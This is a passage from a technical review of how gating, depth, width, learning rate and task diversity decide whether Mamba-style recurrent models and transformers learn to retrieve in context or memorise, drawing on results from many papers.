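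They shifted λ in every head by the same amount before training and changed nothing else. With weak gating, the networks soon left the memorising level and reached almost perfect accuracy. With stronger gating, this took longer, and with Mamba-2's default gate the network was still at the memorising level after 100,000 steps.

This is plausible because the queried keys in the longest lists are about 8,000 tokens back. If the simple formula applied to 10,000 items at that distance, retrieval would grow faster at first only if the network retained at least 99.94% per token.

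The measured waiting times fit the theory less well than Tong and colleagues suggest. They found a linear relationship plausible when they plotted the wait against the factor by which they had multiplied exp(λ). But a is an exponential function of exp(λ), so the theory implies the wait should grow exponentially with that factor. The experiment supports the direction of the effect but not its predicted size.

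The next task was closer to the way a language model chooses among software tools. A four-layer Mamba-2 read a list of logical rules of the form "A implies B", each with a four-digit name. It then had to name a rule that led from a starting statement towards a goal. Most names stayed the same throughout training, so the network could memorise them, but a tenth of the list received new names in every sequence. Two tests separated the strategies:

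- The memory test removed the needed rule from the context, so the network could name it only from its weights.
- The retrieval test included the needed rule under a new name.

Networks with strong gating did well on the memory test for longer and began to pass the retrieval test later. Networks with very weak gating never fully memorised the names. These results are stronger evidence than those from the key-value task, because the two tests measure memorising and retrieval separately in the same network.

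In the last experiment, Tong and colleagues took 1.5-billion-parameter Mamba language models already trained on 300 billion tokens of text, multiplied their forgetting rates by different factors, and then fine-tuned them to call software tools. Each prompt described up to 24 tools and contained a user's request. The tests came from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard benchmark, with longer lists of tools added.

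Models with weaker gating were moderately more accurate. They also made fewer calls to tools that were not on the list, which Tong and colleagues count as hallucinations. Weakening the gating below the level reached in pretraining improved the results further. A 2-billion-parameter transformer did well only on lists no longer than those in training, while all the Mamba models handled longer lists better.

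Tong and colleagues suggest that a call to a missing tool could be a sign of memorising, but the test can't confirm this. The most relevant tool usually came first in the list, farthest from the answer, so a weaker gate would help the model retain that tool's description even if memorising played no part.

### The cost of remembering everything

Weak gating has a drawback when the context is long. Real items are not exactly perpendicular, so every stored example adds a little noise to the answer. Tong and colleagues analysed this with random labels, which leave nothing to memorise, and with random items of d dimensions. If the state forgets nothing and the context has ℓ examples, the error rate is about

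$$\Phi\left(-\sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell-1}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 128 dimensions, the error rate is 16% for 129 examples and 36% for 1,024, and it approaches 50% as the context grows.

Forgetting limits the noise, because the state then holds only about the last τ = exp(−λ) examples, but it also makes distant examples unreadable. With 128 dimensions and τ = 16, the formula gives an error rate of about 6% for an example 16 steps back and 29% for one 32 steps back, however long the context is. The maximum retrieval distance grows in proportion to τ log(d/τ).

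The experiments showed the same trade-off when the relevant item came near the end. Key-value models trained on up to 512 pairs handled lists of up to 2,048 pairs better if their gating was strong at the start of training. In the logical-rules task, models trained on up to eight rules were tested on up to 128, and accuracy stayed perfect with strong gating but fell with weak gating. In tool calling, however, the gate made no visible difference to how well the models handled longer lists.

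Moderate gating worked best when the program that selected the rules or tools was unreliable. A longer list is then more likely to include the right rule or tool, but the network has to handle the extra length as well as retrieve it.

Training changes the gate too little to find the right compromise by itself. In the logical-rules networks, the typical memory length at the start ranged from 0.2 to 21,000 tokens. After 200,000 training steps, lengths of 297 and 17 tokens had become 315 and 14, and the ranking from weakest to strongest gating had not changed. The equations suggest that the gate moves so little because its update is proportional to (a log a)², which is close to zero when the state retains almost nothing or almost everything. Feng and colleagues found the same persistence in Gated DeltaNet, where the trained gate parameters had correlations of 0.93 and 0.94 with their starting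 values.

Still, Tong and colleagues doubt that using a different starting value or removing the gate would be a good remedy, because gating helps on long inputs. They suggest that multiplying the state by a single number may be too crude a way to manage memory, and that better retrieval may require richer updates.

### Other ways to set the gate

Other experiments have changed the gate in tasks where memorising is impossible. In *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024) trained Mamba to copy random strings of 50 characters. They tried four changes to its starting weights:

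- The state begins with almost no forgetting.
- The step size begins near 1.
- The weights that write to the state and those that read from it begin similar, so that matching items find each other.
- The convolution begins by passing its input through unchanged.

In the original Mamba, only the first change had a significant effect. In Mamba-2, the first, third and fourth changes reinforced one another, and many runs reached 100%. After a few hundred training steps, a small four-layer Mamba could copy strings twice as long as those in training with reasonable accuracy, whereas earlier work had needed tens of thousands of steps.

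Random strings contain nothing for the network to memorise, so these results can't come from competition between memorising and lookup. Strong gating also makes the lookup itself slower to learn. In a task with fixed labels, that delay would give the network more time to come to rely on memorising instead.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) proved that an item's influence on a layer's output fades exponentially with distance if every retention value lies strictly between 0 and 1. Mamba showed this pattern both before and during training, and its usual starting values made the fading faster. To counter this, they fixed the retention of two state values in each channel, one at 1 so that it never forgets and the other at 0 so that it holds only the current item. In a two-layer Mamba, fixing only the value that never forgets raised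 average accuracy on associative recall from 72% to 84%. With 256 pairs in the context, accuracy rose from 36% to 56%.

Feng and colleagues gave the heads different memory lengths instead of weakening all the gates. Their method, DAMI, spaces these lengths from 1 to 4,096 tokens and also adjusts how strongly the gates in each layer respond to the input. They tested it on language models with about 100 million parameters, which had to find a fact planted in a long text:

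| Model | Usual starting values | DAMI |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 10.0% | 24.4% |
| KDA | 26.4% | 43.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 30.4% | 44.4% |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 30.3% | 43.7% |
| RWKV-7 | 23.9% | 29.2% |

Long memory was essential in Gated DeltaNet. With a longest setting of 1,024 tokens instead of 4,096, accuracy fell to 23.1%, lower than with the usual starting values. A mixture of memory lengths might ease the trade-off that Tong and colleagues describe, since some heads can retain distant items while others hold little noise. But accuracy on more realistic retrieval tasks hardly changed, and for Mamba-2 it was only 4% with either set of starting values. Each result comes from a single trained model.

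### Where the gate is not to blame

Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, compared update rules with and without gates at equal state size. On associative recall, the gated versions learned more slowly and gradually approached the ungated ones. Larger differences appeared when single layers had to copy 4,096 random tokens:

| Update rule | Tokens copied correctly |
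|---|---|
| Linear attention, no gate | 91.4% |
| DeltaNet, no gate | 90.4% |
| Gated DeltaNet, one gate per head | 88.0% |
| Gated linear attention, one gate per head | 83.7% |
| Gated linear attention, one gate per channel | 66.8% |
| KDA, one gate per channel | 48.5% |

The layers with a gate for each channel did worst because many of their channels never learned to stop forgetting. The state was the same size in all the layers compared, so its capacity can't explain the ranking.

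DeltaNet also shows that removing the gate isn't enough for reliable copying. It has no such gate, and new input overwrites only what the state holds under similar keys. Even so, after ordinary training on text, a DeltaNet language model correctly predicted only 56% of the tokens when repeating a 2,048-token passage, compared with 95% for a transformer. Further training on copying raised DeltaNet's accuracy to 99.8% on passages twice as long. The model had enough memory for the task, but it had not learned to use that memory from ordinary text.

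Lindqvist and Orvieto then changed the data instead of the architecture. For the last fifth of training, they repeated stretches of text later in the same context, so that about a tenth of the text was repetition. They also gave more weight in the loss to tokens that the model predicted better with a long context than with a short one. Together, the two changes raised accuracy at extracting facts from documents by an average of 18.5 percentage points across four recurrent models, three of which had a forgetting gate. General language modelling became slightly worse. Transformers also benefited from this training, so networks that forget are not the only ones that need repetition in the data.

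## Depth, width and sensitivity to the learning rate

Attention normally needs two layers to look up an example, while one Mamba layer can be enough. Mamba gains more from extra width than from extra depth. It learns the lookup only at certain learning rates, so a coarse search over learning rates can miss them and make Mamba seem unable to learn it.

### What each attention layer reads and writes

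Suppose a network reads A 6 C 7 A and should answer 6. With one attention layer, the final A can find the earlier A because the two match. But the earlier A's position contains no information about the 6, because each position can use only the tokens up to that point.

An induction head continues a sequence such as "A 6 … A" with 6. The first layer copies the A to the position of the 6, and the second layer finds it there when A appears again. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two attention layers with one head each are enough to do this, even without the MLPs that usually follow attention. In its construction, the first layer uses only relative position, and the second uses only the match between query and key.

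Trained networks can also divide the work this way. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) cut the direct path from the first layer's heads to the output in a two-layer attention model, but still let the second layer use their results. Accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%. Earlier in training, the first-layer heads had contributed to the output directly.

### A lower bound for one layer

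Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a single attention layer must be very large to do the same job. In their version of the task, the network must output the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current one, or a special symbol if there was none. If a one-layer transformer with h heads, embedding dimension m and p bits of precision solves this for sequences of length n, then

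$$h\,m\,p = \Omega(n)$$

which means that the product must grow at least in proportion to n.

The proof turns the network into a way of sending messages. Alice has k bits, f₁ to f_k, and Bob wants to know the one at position i. Alice doesn't know i, so her message has to contain at least k bits. Together they write the sequence

e₁ f₁ e₂ f₂ … e_k f_k ?

where Bob sets e_i to "?" and every other e to 0. The only earlier "?" is at e_i, so the correct output at the end is f_i. An attention layer computes a weighted average to which each token contributes separately. Alice can therefore add up the contributions of her own tokens and send Bob the totals, which take a number of bits proportional to hmp. Bob adds his own tokens' contributions and reads off the answer. Since the message needs at least k bits, hmp must grow in proportion to k, and therefore to n.

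The theorem assumes exact answers on every sequence and holds even with an alphabet of three symbols. It allows any positional encoding and any processing of individual tokens before or after attention. A two-layer model needs only a constant number of heads, constant width and precision that grows as log n, if the alphabet has at most n symbols.

The bound does not rule out a wide one-layer network. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained transformers to recall tokens from sequences of length 500. One layer succeeded at a width of 128 or more, while two layers needed a width of only 16. A single layer can gather most of the context at one position, where the MLP does the matching, but this is inefficient.

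For short sequences, the bound rules out very little. The eight labels in an Omniglot prompt contain fewer than 90 bits, while one head of width 64 at 16-bit precision gives hmp = 1,024. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a one-layer transformer to fail on Omniglot, although such a model might still be hard to train.

### One and two layers on associative recall

Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, compared attention with recurrent models in more than 3,000 training runs on associative recall and copying. The recall task used a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and several queries per sequence. Sequences had 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens with 4, 8, 16 or 64 key-value pairs. The models had one or two layers, each with an MLP, and six widths from 64 to 2,048. Okpekpe and Orvieto used three random seeds and reported the best learning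 rate for each configuration.

Two-layer attention solved every version of the task, even at a width of 64. One-layer attention never did better than guessing, and extra width made no difference. On average it got one pair right per sequence, the same as a network that outputs a random value from the context. With 64 pairs, that is an accuracy of 1.6%, close to the 2% that Okpekpe and Orvieto report for one-layer attention in a later comparison. They suggest instead that getting one pair right may reflect a limited memory.

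The theorem of Sanford and colleagues does not predict this failure at the larger widths. Sixty-four values from this vocabulary contain at most 832 bits, while one head of width 2,048 at 16-bit precision gives hmp = 32,768. Either training failed to find a solution that exists, or a single MLP could not do the matching. Allen-Zhu's one-layer success at a width of 128 shows that the outcome also depends on the details of the task.

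One-layer Mamba could solve the task when its learning rate was well tuned. With 256 tokens and 16 pairs, a width of 64 was enough. Hyena needed a width of 1,024 on the same data, and in general its width had to exceed the sequence length. Among one-layer recurrent models in a comparison of position codes, Mamba averaged 99%, while Hyena, H3 and RWKV averaged between 19% and 33%.

On the recall task, more than two layers brought no further improvement. The copying task shows the effect of width more clearly:

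| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 | 1,024 | 150 million | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

Both larger Mamba models match the transformer's parameter count, but only the wider one can copy. Comparing architectures at equal parameter counts can therefore mislead if the extra parameters add depth rather than width.

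Okpekpe and Orvieto attribute the benefit of width to the larger state, which has to compress the past less. But state size alone does not explain the table. The total state grows with layers times width, so the 24-layer model has about 45% more state than the 12-layer model that succeeded. Koren and colleagues proved that extra layers in their simplified Mamba act like extra state values in a single layer, and their trained models fitted this rule. By this rule, the deeper model should have had enough memory. Their theory concerns recall rather than copying, and they reported the best of several runs, but the deeper model's failure still suggests that deep, narrow Mamba models are hard to train.

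### A convolution in place of a layer

The first attention layer in an induction circuit only moves each item one step along. A short convolution like Mamba's can do this more cheaply. Okpekpe and Orvieto added one to a one-layer attention model, applying it to the inputs of the queries, the keys, the values or all three:

| One-layer model | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attention | 2% |
| Attention, convolution on queries | 2% |
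| Attention, convolution on keys | 99% |
| Attention, convolution on values | 99% |
| Attention, convolution on all three | 99% |
| Mamba | 99% |
| Mamba without its convolution | 98% |

With a convolution on the keys, the key at the 6 also reflects the A before it, so the final A can attend to that position directly. The theorem of Sanford and colleagues no longer applies, because each token's contribution now also depends on its neighbour. The result for values is harder to explain if the convolution includes no later tokens, because the value at the earlier A would still lack information about the 6. A convolution that included later tokens would supply it.

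*KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) proves that one attention layer can represent induction if its keys and values can shift by one token. *Test-time regression* (2025) shows theoretically that one short convolution and one layer of linear attention are enough for recall with several queries. In Allen-Zhu's experiment, adding a convolution over four tokens let a one-layer transformer succeed at a width of 16, the same width a two-layer transformer needed.

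The last row of the table conflicts with other results. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, also tuned the learning rate for each model, but their Mamba failed at recall without its convolution. A convolution over two items was enough to restore recall. Koren and colleagues saw the same failure in their simplified model. Part of the difference may come from training, since Okpekpe and Orvieto asked about several pairs per sequence and made 50 passes through the data, while Arora and colleagues asked about one pair and made 16 passes. A full Mamba layer can in principle link neighbouring items without a convolution, because the gate at the value multiplies a state that already contains the key, but it may need more training to learn this solution.

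Arora and colleagues also traced how two-layer models solve the task. They corrupted the relevant key in the input, then restored the original activations at one position just before the second layer. In attention models, restoring the activations at the value's position brought back the right answer, so the first layer had copied the key there. In most Mamba models, only restoring those at the query's position worked, because the first layer had already completed the lookup.

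The data can change how many layers Mamba uses. In a second task, Arora and colleagues generated sequences with a tree structure, so a key and its value were not always adjacent. Mamba without a convolution learned this task in two layers, storing the key at the value's position as attention does. At a width of 256, it gave the right answer a probability of 93.4%.

### One Mamba layer on Markov chains

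Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *From Markov to Laplace*, found a similar difference in depth on a task that requires counting. They generated each sequence from a new random Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the last k symbols. The network has to estimate these probabilities from the sequence, and memorising earlier chains doesn't help. For sequences of 0s and 1s, the best possible estimate that j comes next is

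$$\frac{n_j + \beta}{n + 2\beta}$$

where n is the number of times the current k symbols have appeared before, n_j is how often j followed them, and β reflects how the experimenters generated the chains. If β = 1 and a 1 has followed the current symbol on six of eight occasions, the estimate for another 1 is 7/10.

A one-layer Mamba matched this estimate closely. A two-layer transformer was slightly less exact, and a one-layer transformer failed. For k = 1, Bondaschi and colleagues proved that one simplified Mamba layer can compute the estimate exactly for any finite number of symbols. A convolution over two items identifies each transition, the state adds it to a running count, and the current symbol selects which counts to read. The trained model's gate stayed near 1, so old counts did not fade. In sequences where a token marked a switch to a new chain, the gate dropped to zero at that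 token and cleared the counts.

In the experiments with larger k, the convolution had to cover at least k + 1 items. The state must also grow as 2^k, even with extra recurrent layers. Transformers avoid this growth. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two attention layers with one head each can represent the lookup for any k.

The convolution also helped on ordinary text, more in Mamba than in a transformer. In models with about 14.5 million parameters, adding one lowered perplexity from 30.68 to 27.55 for Mamba-2 and from 29.28 to 28.67 for a transformer. The benefit shrank as the number of layers grew, possibly because other layers performed the same function.

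### A narrow window of learning rates

Okpekpe and Orvieto found that attention solved recall over a wide range of learning rates, while Mamba and Hyena had near-zero accuracy at most rates and near-perfect accuracy at a few. Mamba and a transformer differed in the same way on the copying task.

The *Zoology* recall code was rerun with its original learning rates and then with more closely spaced ones to see how sensitivity to the learning rate affects comparisons. The finer search improved the recurrent models in general and helped Mamba most, allowing it to solve sequences much longer than its width. Earlier work had concluded that recurrent models need a width roughly equal to the sequence length, but for Mamba that apparent limit came largely from not trying the right learning rate.

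Some architectures still did worse than others after the learning rate was tuned. Arora and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.03 on recall with 32 pairs. At a width of 256, attention gave the right answer a probability of 100% and Mamba 90%, but Hyena reached only 30% and H3 1%.

Recurrent models also differ in their sensitivity to the learning rate. Mamba-2 was slightly less sensitive than Mamba, and DeltaNet was about as robust as a transformer at widths up to 256. Okpekpe and Orvieto suspect that Mamba is more sensitive because its gate weakens the error signal from distant items, which DeltaNet's update need not do. They did not test this by changing only the gate.

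### What the window implies for null results

Chan and colleagues tested 2-layer and 12-layer versions of each recurrent network, with 15 random learning rates per version between 0.00001 and 0.1. If they drew these uniformly on a logarithmic scale, and LSTMs learn in context only within a window whose highest rate is twice its lowest, all 15 runs of one version would miss the window about 31% of the time. All 30 LSTM runs would miss it about 10% of the time, or about 26% if the window's highest rate were only 1.5 times its lowest.

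Lee and colleagues' grid had a similar weakness. They used three learning rates, spaced about a factor of three apart, so a window spanning a factor of two would fall between neighbouring rates about 40% of the time. This could help explain why their best LSTM did so much better at recall than the average one. However, Okpekpe and Orvieto tested newer recurrent models, not LSTMs or plain RNNs, so the width of the window for those networks is unknown.

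A narrow range of workable learning rates cannot fully explain why recurrent networks memorised bursty data. Okpekpe and Orvieto's task uses random pairs in every sequence, so a network has nothing to learn except the lookup. On Omniglot, the recurrent networks did memorise, so their learning rates worked for memorising. The learning rate could explain the result only if the range that works for the lookup were narrower than the range that works for memorising, and neither recall nor copying tasks can test that.

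RetNet's results are evidence against an explanation based on learning rate alone. With the same three learning rates, it mastered recall but almost always memorised on Omniglot.

### Depth when the training data also vary

The evidence about depth is partly mathematical and partly experimental:

| Result | Theorem | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| One attention layer must grow with sequence length | Sanford and colleagues | |
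| One attention layer fails at recall up to a width of 2,048 | | Okpekpe and Orvieto |
| Two attention layers are enough for induction | *How Transformers Get Rich* | Okpekpe and Orvieto |
| A convolution and one recurrent layer are enough | Koren and colleagues, Bondaschi and colleagues | Koren and colleagues, Bondaschi and colleagues |
| Mamba gains more from width than from depth | | Okpekpe and Orvieto |

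None of these results comes from varying burstiness or class count. The Omniglot experiments provide only part of the missing evidence. Chan and colleagues compared recurrent networks of two depths on a single mixture of data, and Kapl and colleagues compared transformers with 4 and 12 layers on data in which every sequence was bursty. Lee and colleagues varied both burstiness and depth, but their averages combine results from different depths.

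He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, varied depth together with the number of training tasks. Each task was a rule of the form

$$z = ax + by \pmod{29}$$

with its own a and b, which gives 841 possible tasks. The network read up to 32 examples of x, y and z and had to predict each z without seeing a or b. The experimenters trained transformers with 2, 4 and 6 blocks, each block being an attention layer followed by an MLP, and tested them on tasks absent from training.

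At every depth, the models solved new tasks only if the training set contained enough different ones, but the number depended on depth. These are the results when 60% of the possible inputs appeared in training:

| Blocks | 256 training tasks | 512 training tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Fails on new tasks | Solves many new tasks |
| 4 | Keeps some ability at the end of training | Solves new tasks |
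| 6 | Gains the ability, then loses it | Solves new tasks and keeps the ability |

The effect of task diversity therefore depends on depth. With 256 tasks, the 4-block model ends training better at new tasks than either the shallower model or the 6-block model. He et al. attribute the 6-block model's loss of this ability to competition from memorising, for which it has more capacity. The ability could also fade in 4-block models, but not when the training data contained enough tasks or inputs.

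Depth also changed the models' method. The 2-block model used an earlier example whose inputs could be multiplied to give the current ones. If x = 1 and y = 2 gave z = 5, for instance, then x = 3 and y = 6 must give 15. With random inputs, even 31 earlier examples include a suitable one only about 65% of the time. The 4-block model could also add multiples of several examples together, which in principle needs just two examples that are not multiples of each other. The 2-block model barely learned to do this and made more errors on new tasks.

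He and colleagues conclude that two blocks are the minimum for solving new tasks, but they list no one-block models among their experiments. All their models had a width of 512, so the deeper ones were also larger, by about three million parameters per extra block. They tuned the learning rate and weight penalty on 2-block models and reused them for the deeper ones, which might have affected how long the ability to solve new tasks lasted. Every batch contained all the training tasks equally often and with the same inputs, and the models did not learn without this design.

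## Model size, state size and the number of training tasks

In work by He and colleagues, depth changed how many training tasks a transformer needs before it can solve new ones. This number is called the task-diversity threshold. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) measured the threshold for linear regression, then varied the network's width, depth and regularisation to see whether it changed.

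### Two ways to answer a regression prompt

Each task is a list w of eight numbers. A prompt contains up to 16 examples, each with a random input x and an output y equal to w·x plus noise of variance 0.25. The transformer predicts each output from the examples before it. Training uses M fixed tasks, drawn once from a Gaussian distribution. Every training prompt uses one of these tasks with new inputs and noise, so the transformer can memorise the tasks but not the prompts.

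Two formulas give the best possible estimate of w under different assumptions. The first assumes that the prompt comes from one of the M training tasks:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{train}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i \cdot x_j)^2\right)$$

This is an average of the training tasks, weighted by how well each one fits the examples. Raventós and colleagues call it dMMSE, for "discrete minimum mean squared error". When σ² is 0.25, a task whose total squared error is 1 lower than another's gets about 7.4 times as much weight. The formula uses the context only to identify a task that the network has stored in its weights.

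The second formula assumes that w could be any list of numbers from the Gaussian distribution. It is ridge regression:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

Here X has one row for each example, y lists the outputs and I is the identity matrix. The formula doesn't depend on the training tasks, so it works equally well on new ones. dMMSE has the lowest possible error on the training tasks, so a network that converges to ridge regression instead has a higher training loss than necessary.

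### Where the threshold lies

The base model was a transformer with 8 layers and a width of 128, trained for 500,000 steps in batches of 256 sequences. When it was trained on up to about 64 tasks, its error on those tasks closely followed that of dMMSE, and it did much worse than ridge regression on new tasks. With more training tasks, its predictions gradually moved towards those of ridge regression.

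To find a sharper boundary, Raventós and colleagues trained the model on more sequences from the same tasks. With up to 2¹⁴ tasks (16,384), the extra training brought the network closer to dMMSE. With 2¹⁵ tasks (32,768) or more, it brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though no tasks were added. The threshold therefore lies between these two numbers, at roughly 23,000 tasks. Larger batches and longer training both gave the same result.

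Another test used new tasks lying between pairs of training tasks. With 32 training tasks, the model did no better than dMMSE at the midpoint. With 1,024, it beat dMMSE but did not match ridge regression, and with 32,768 it matched ridge regression.

Imprecise storage of the training tasks can't fully explain the transformer's success on new tasks. Raventós and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing each stored task in dMMSE with a small Gaussian cloud and choosing the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. From 2¹³ training tasks upwards, the transformer still did better than this blurred version.

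### Width, depth and weight decay

A smaller transformer, with 4 layers and a width of 64, had a much lower threshold of about 2^11.5, or 2,900 tasks. Using eight times as much training data did not change this threshold. Above it, the small model's learning curves looked like those of a model trained on a new task in every sequence.

With up to 2¹⁰ tasks, the small model first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it towards dMMSE. The number of steps it took to come closest to ridge regression grew as M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks roughly doubled the number of steps. With more than 2¹⁰ tasks, the model kept getting closer to ridge regression for all two million steps.

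Raventós and colleagues then changed one property at a time:

- Making the small model wider or deeper raised its threshold.
- Making the base model wider had no visible effect on its threshold.
- Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the base model's threshold but moved its predictions further from ridge regression.

A larger model can therefore need more diverse data than a smaller one, but only up to a certain size. The base model has about eight times as many weights in its layers as the small one, and its threshold is also about eight times as high. The threshold does not always grow with model size, though, because widening the base model did not raise it further. Raventós and colleagues suggest that the small model's threshold depends on its capacity, while the base model has more capacity than it needs.

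The small model has a lower threshold, so it switches strategy on less diverse data than the base model, but it carries out the new strategy less accurately. Even with unlimited tasks, its predictions were further from ridge regression than the base model's.

### Memorising, identifying and learning

A model can also be too small to learn in context at all. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) varied both the number of tasks and the size of the model, training a separate model for each combination.

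The tasks came from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each task used one random matrix to mix the pixels of every image and shuffled the ten labels. The network read a sequence of images from a single task, with each label arriving one step after its image, and had to predict the label of the latest image.

The first model tested was an MLP that saw only one image and no examples, so it had to memorise how each task transformed the digits. The number of tasks it could fit grew linearly with its size, but it never succeeded on new tasks.

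The transformer, which did see examples, could fit a seemingly unlimited number of tasks and also solve new ones once both the model and the number of tasks were large enough. This took at least 2¹³ (8,192) tasks. If the model was too small or there were too few tasks, it failed on new tasks.

Kirsch and colleagues measured how much accuracy improved between the first and last predictions in a sequence. As the number of tasks increased, the transformer passed through three phases:

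| Phase | Improvement on training tasks | Improvement on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Memorises tasks | None, because it is accurate from the start | None |
| Identifies tasks | Yes | None |
| Learns in general | Yes | Yes, even with images of clothing instead of digits |

The middle phase resembles dMMSE, since the examples only help the network recognise a task it already knows.

Kirsch and colleagues trained 32 transformers of width 64 for each number of tasks. Few runs ended between the last two phases. Near 6,000 tasks, some runs ended with a general solution and others with a memorised one. With more tasks, all runs generalised. This figure is lower than the one for the usual width of 256, which would fit a threshold that rises with model size, but a single comparison is weak evidence.

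More tasks can also make training harder. The loss often stayed on a long plateau, lasting about 35,000 steps in one case, before it suddenly fell. More tasks lengthened the plateau and larger batches shortened it. After 50,000 steps, models trained with small batches either had memorised or were still on the plateau, and models trained with larger batches also remained there when there were too many tasks. Researchers using a fixed training budget could therefore wrongly conclude that very diverse data prevent in-context learning.

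One way to remove the plateau was to make the data less uniform by using the same order of labels in part of every batch. The network then memorised that order first and learned to generalise afterwards. Weight decay helped less than in the regression experiment. Even with strong weight decay, models that had memorised 1,024 or 16,384 tasks did not later switch to a general solution.

### State size and parameter count

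Kirsch and colleagues also compared architectures. These are the accuracies on the 100th image after training on transformed MNIST digits, where guessing gives 10%:

| Test images | LSTM | Transformer | VSML |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 25.4% | 73.7% | 79.0% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 28.1% | 62.2% | 68.5% |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 18.1% | 53.4% | 54.7% |
| Random images with random labels | 58.7% | 100% | 100% |
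| Photographs (CIFAR10) | 12.1% | 19.4% | 24.1% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 11.1% | 14.6% | 17.5% |

VSML is a network of many small LSTMs that share their weights, which lets it have a large state with few parameters. It did best on most of these tests, so recurrence alone did not prevent in-context learning.

The LSTM in the table and the default transformer both had a width of 256, and the transformer had four layers. By a rough count, each has between three and four million weights. But the LSTM carries only 256 memory-cell values from one image to the next, while the transformer holds about 200,000 numbers in its keys and values after 100 images.

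To separate the effect of state size from that of parameter count, Kirsch and colleagues trained several architectures with different state sizes, including an LSTM whose state is a matrix and a version of VSML without some of its built-in symmetries. State size predicted accuracy better than parameter count did. Architectures with the same state size reached similar accuracy, even when their parameter counts differed greatly.

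This makes sense for the task because the state has to store everything the network has learned from up to 100 images, and adding parameters without enlarging the state doesn't help it store more.

However, state size can't be the whole explanation. Kirsch and colleagues found LSTMs wider than 256 harder to train, so the LSTM's low accuracy is partly due to training difficulty. Lindqvist and Orvieto's recurrent layers also differed widely in copying accuracy despite having equal state sizes, and an LSTM's memory is already large enough for Omniglot.

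### Why size can push either way

A larger network may learn to match examples sooner, which would lower the threshold, but it may also memorise more tasks, or memorise them faster, which would raise it. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) provides a way to work out the net effect.

One study trained a one-layer transformer on M random items, each with a fixed label of 1 or −1. Every prompt contained 100 items with their labels, followed by a query that matched one of them. Each item and its label formed a single token, so one attention layer was enough to look up the query's label. The network memorised the labels when M was well below about 10,000 and learned in context when M was well above that.

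To explain the threshold, Nguyen and Reddy split the network into two parts. An MLP sees only the query and memorises its label. The attention layer looks for the matching item, and two numbers describe it: β, the strength of the match, and w, the weight on the label it finds. The network adds the scores from both parts. With N items in the context, the attention layer at first learns at the rates

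$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{\beta} - c_2 w\right), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\, w\, e^{\beta}$$

The factor c₁ is the average probability that the MLP assigns to the wrong label. It starts at about 1/2 and falls towards zero as the MLP memorises, which slows learning of the lookup. The other factor, c₂, stays between 0 and 1.

If the MLP never memorised anything, the attention layer would need a time of about

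$$t_{\text{lookup}} \approx N\sqrt{2\pi}\, e^{-\beta_0}$$

where β₀ is the starting value of β. The total signal that the attention layer receives before the MLP has memorised everything is

$$I_M = 2\int_0^\infty c_1(t)\, dt$$

The network learns in context if t_lookup is smaller than I_M. There are two ways this can happen:

- The MLP is too small to memorise all M items. Then c₁ never reaches zero, I_M is infinite, and the lookup always emerges eventually.
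- The MLP is large enough to memorise everything but takes too long, so the lookup emerges first.

The second explanation was correct for their network. The MLP could memorise 50,000 items, five times the threshold, so its capacity was not the limit. In separate experiments, they found that I_M grows roughly as M^0.7.

This exponent shows how speed affects the threshold. If a larger network kept the same exponent, the threshold would change as follows:

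| Change in the larger network | Threshold, starting from 10,000 items |
|---|---|
| Learns the lookup in half the time | About 3,700 |
| Memorises in half the time | About 27,000 |
| Does both in half the time | 10,000 |

So a larger network needs less diversity in its training data only if size speeds up the lookup more than it speeds up memorising. Nguyen and Reddy kept the MLP's width at 512, so they did not test the effects of size in the table, which come from applying their formula.

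The formula also predicts that the threshold grows with context length as N^1.43, and the measured exponent was 1.41. Doubling the number of items in the context therefore multiplies the threshold by about 2.7. The formula also explains why runs near the threshold end in different ways. A small difference in β₀ has a large effect on t_lookup, so each of about 250 such runs either learned the lookup fairly early or did not learn it at all.

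The balance of labels in the context also mattered. In random prompts, one label is usually slightly more common, and that label is slightly more likely to be correct. This initially moves w in the right direction. When every prompt contained exactly 50 of each label, the threshold was much higher and many more runs failed.

There is better evidence that size helps a model memorise than that it helps the model learn the lookup sooner. The number of tasks that Kirsch and colleagues' MLPs could fit grew in proportion to the size of the network. Kapl and colleagues found that their deeper standard transformer learned in context later than the shallower one, which is evidence against size speeding up learning of the lookup.

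### Size and transience

If larger models memorise more easily, their in-context learning might also fade sooner. Singh and colleagues tested this in their 2023 Omniglot experiments, in which every training sequence was bursty.

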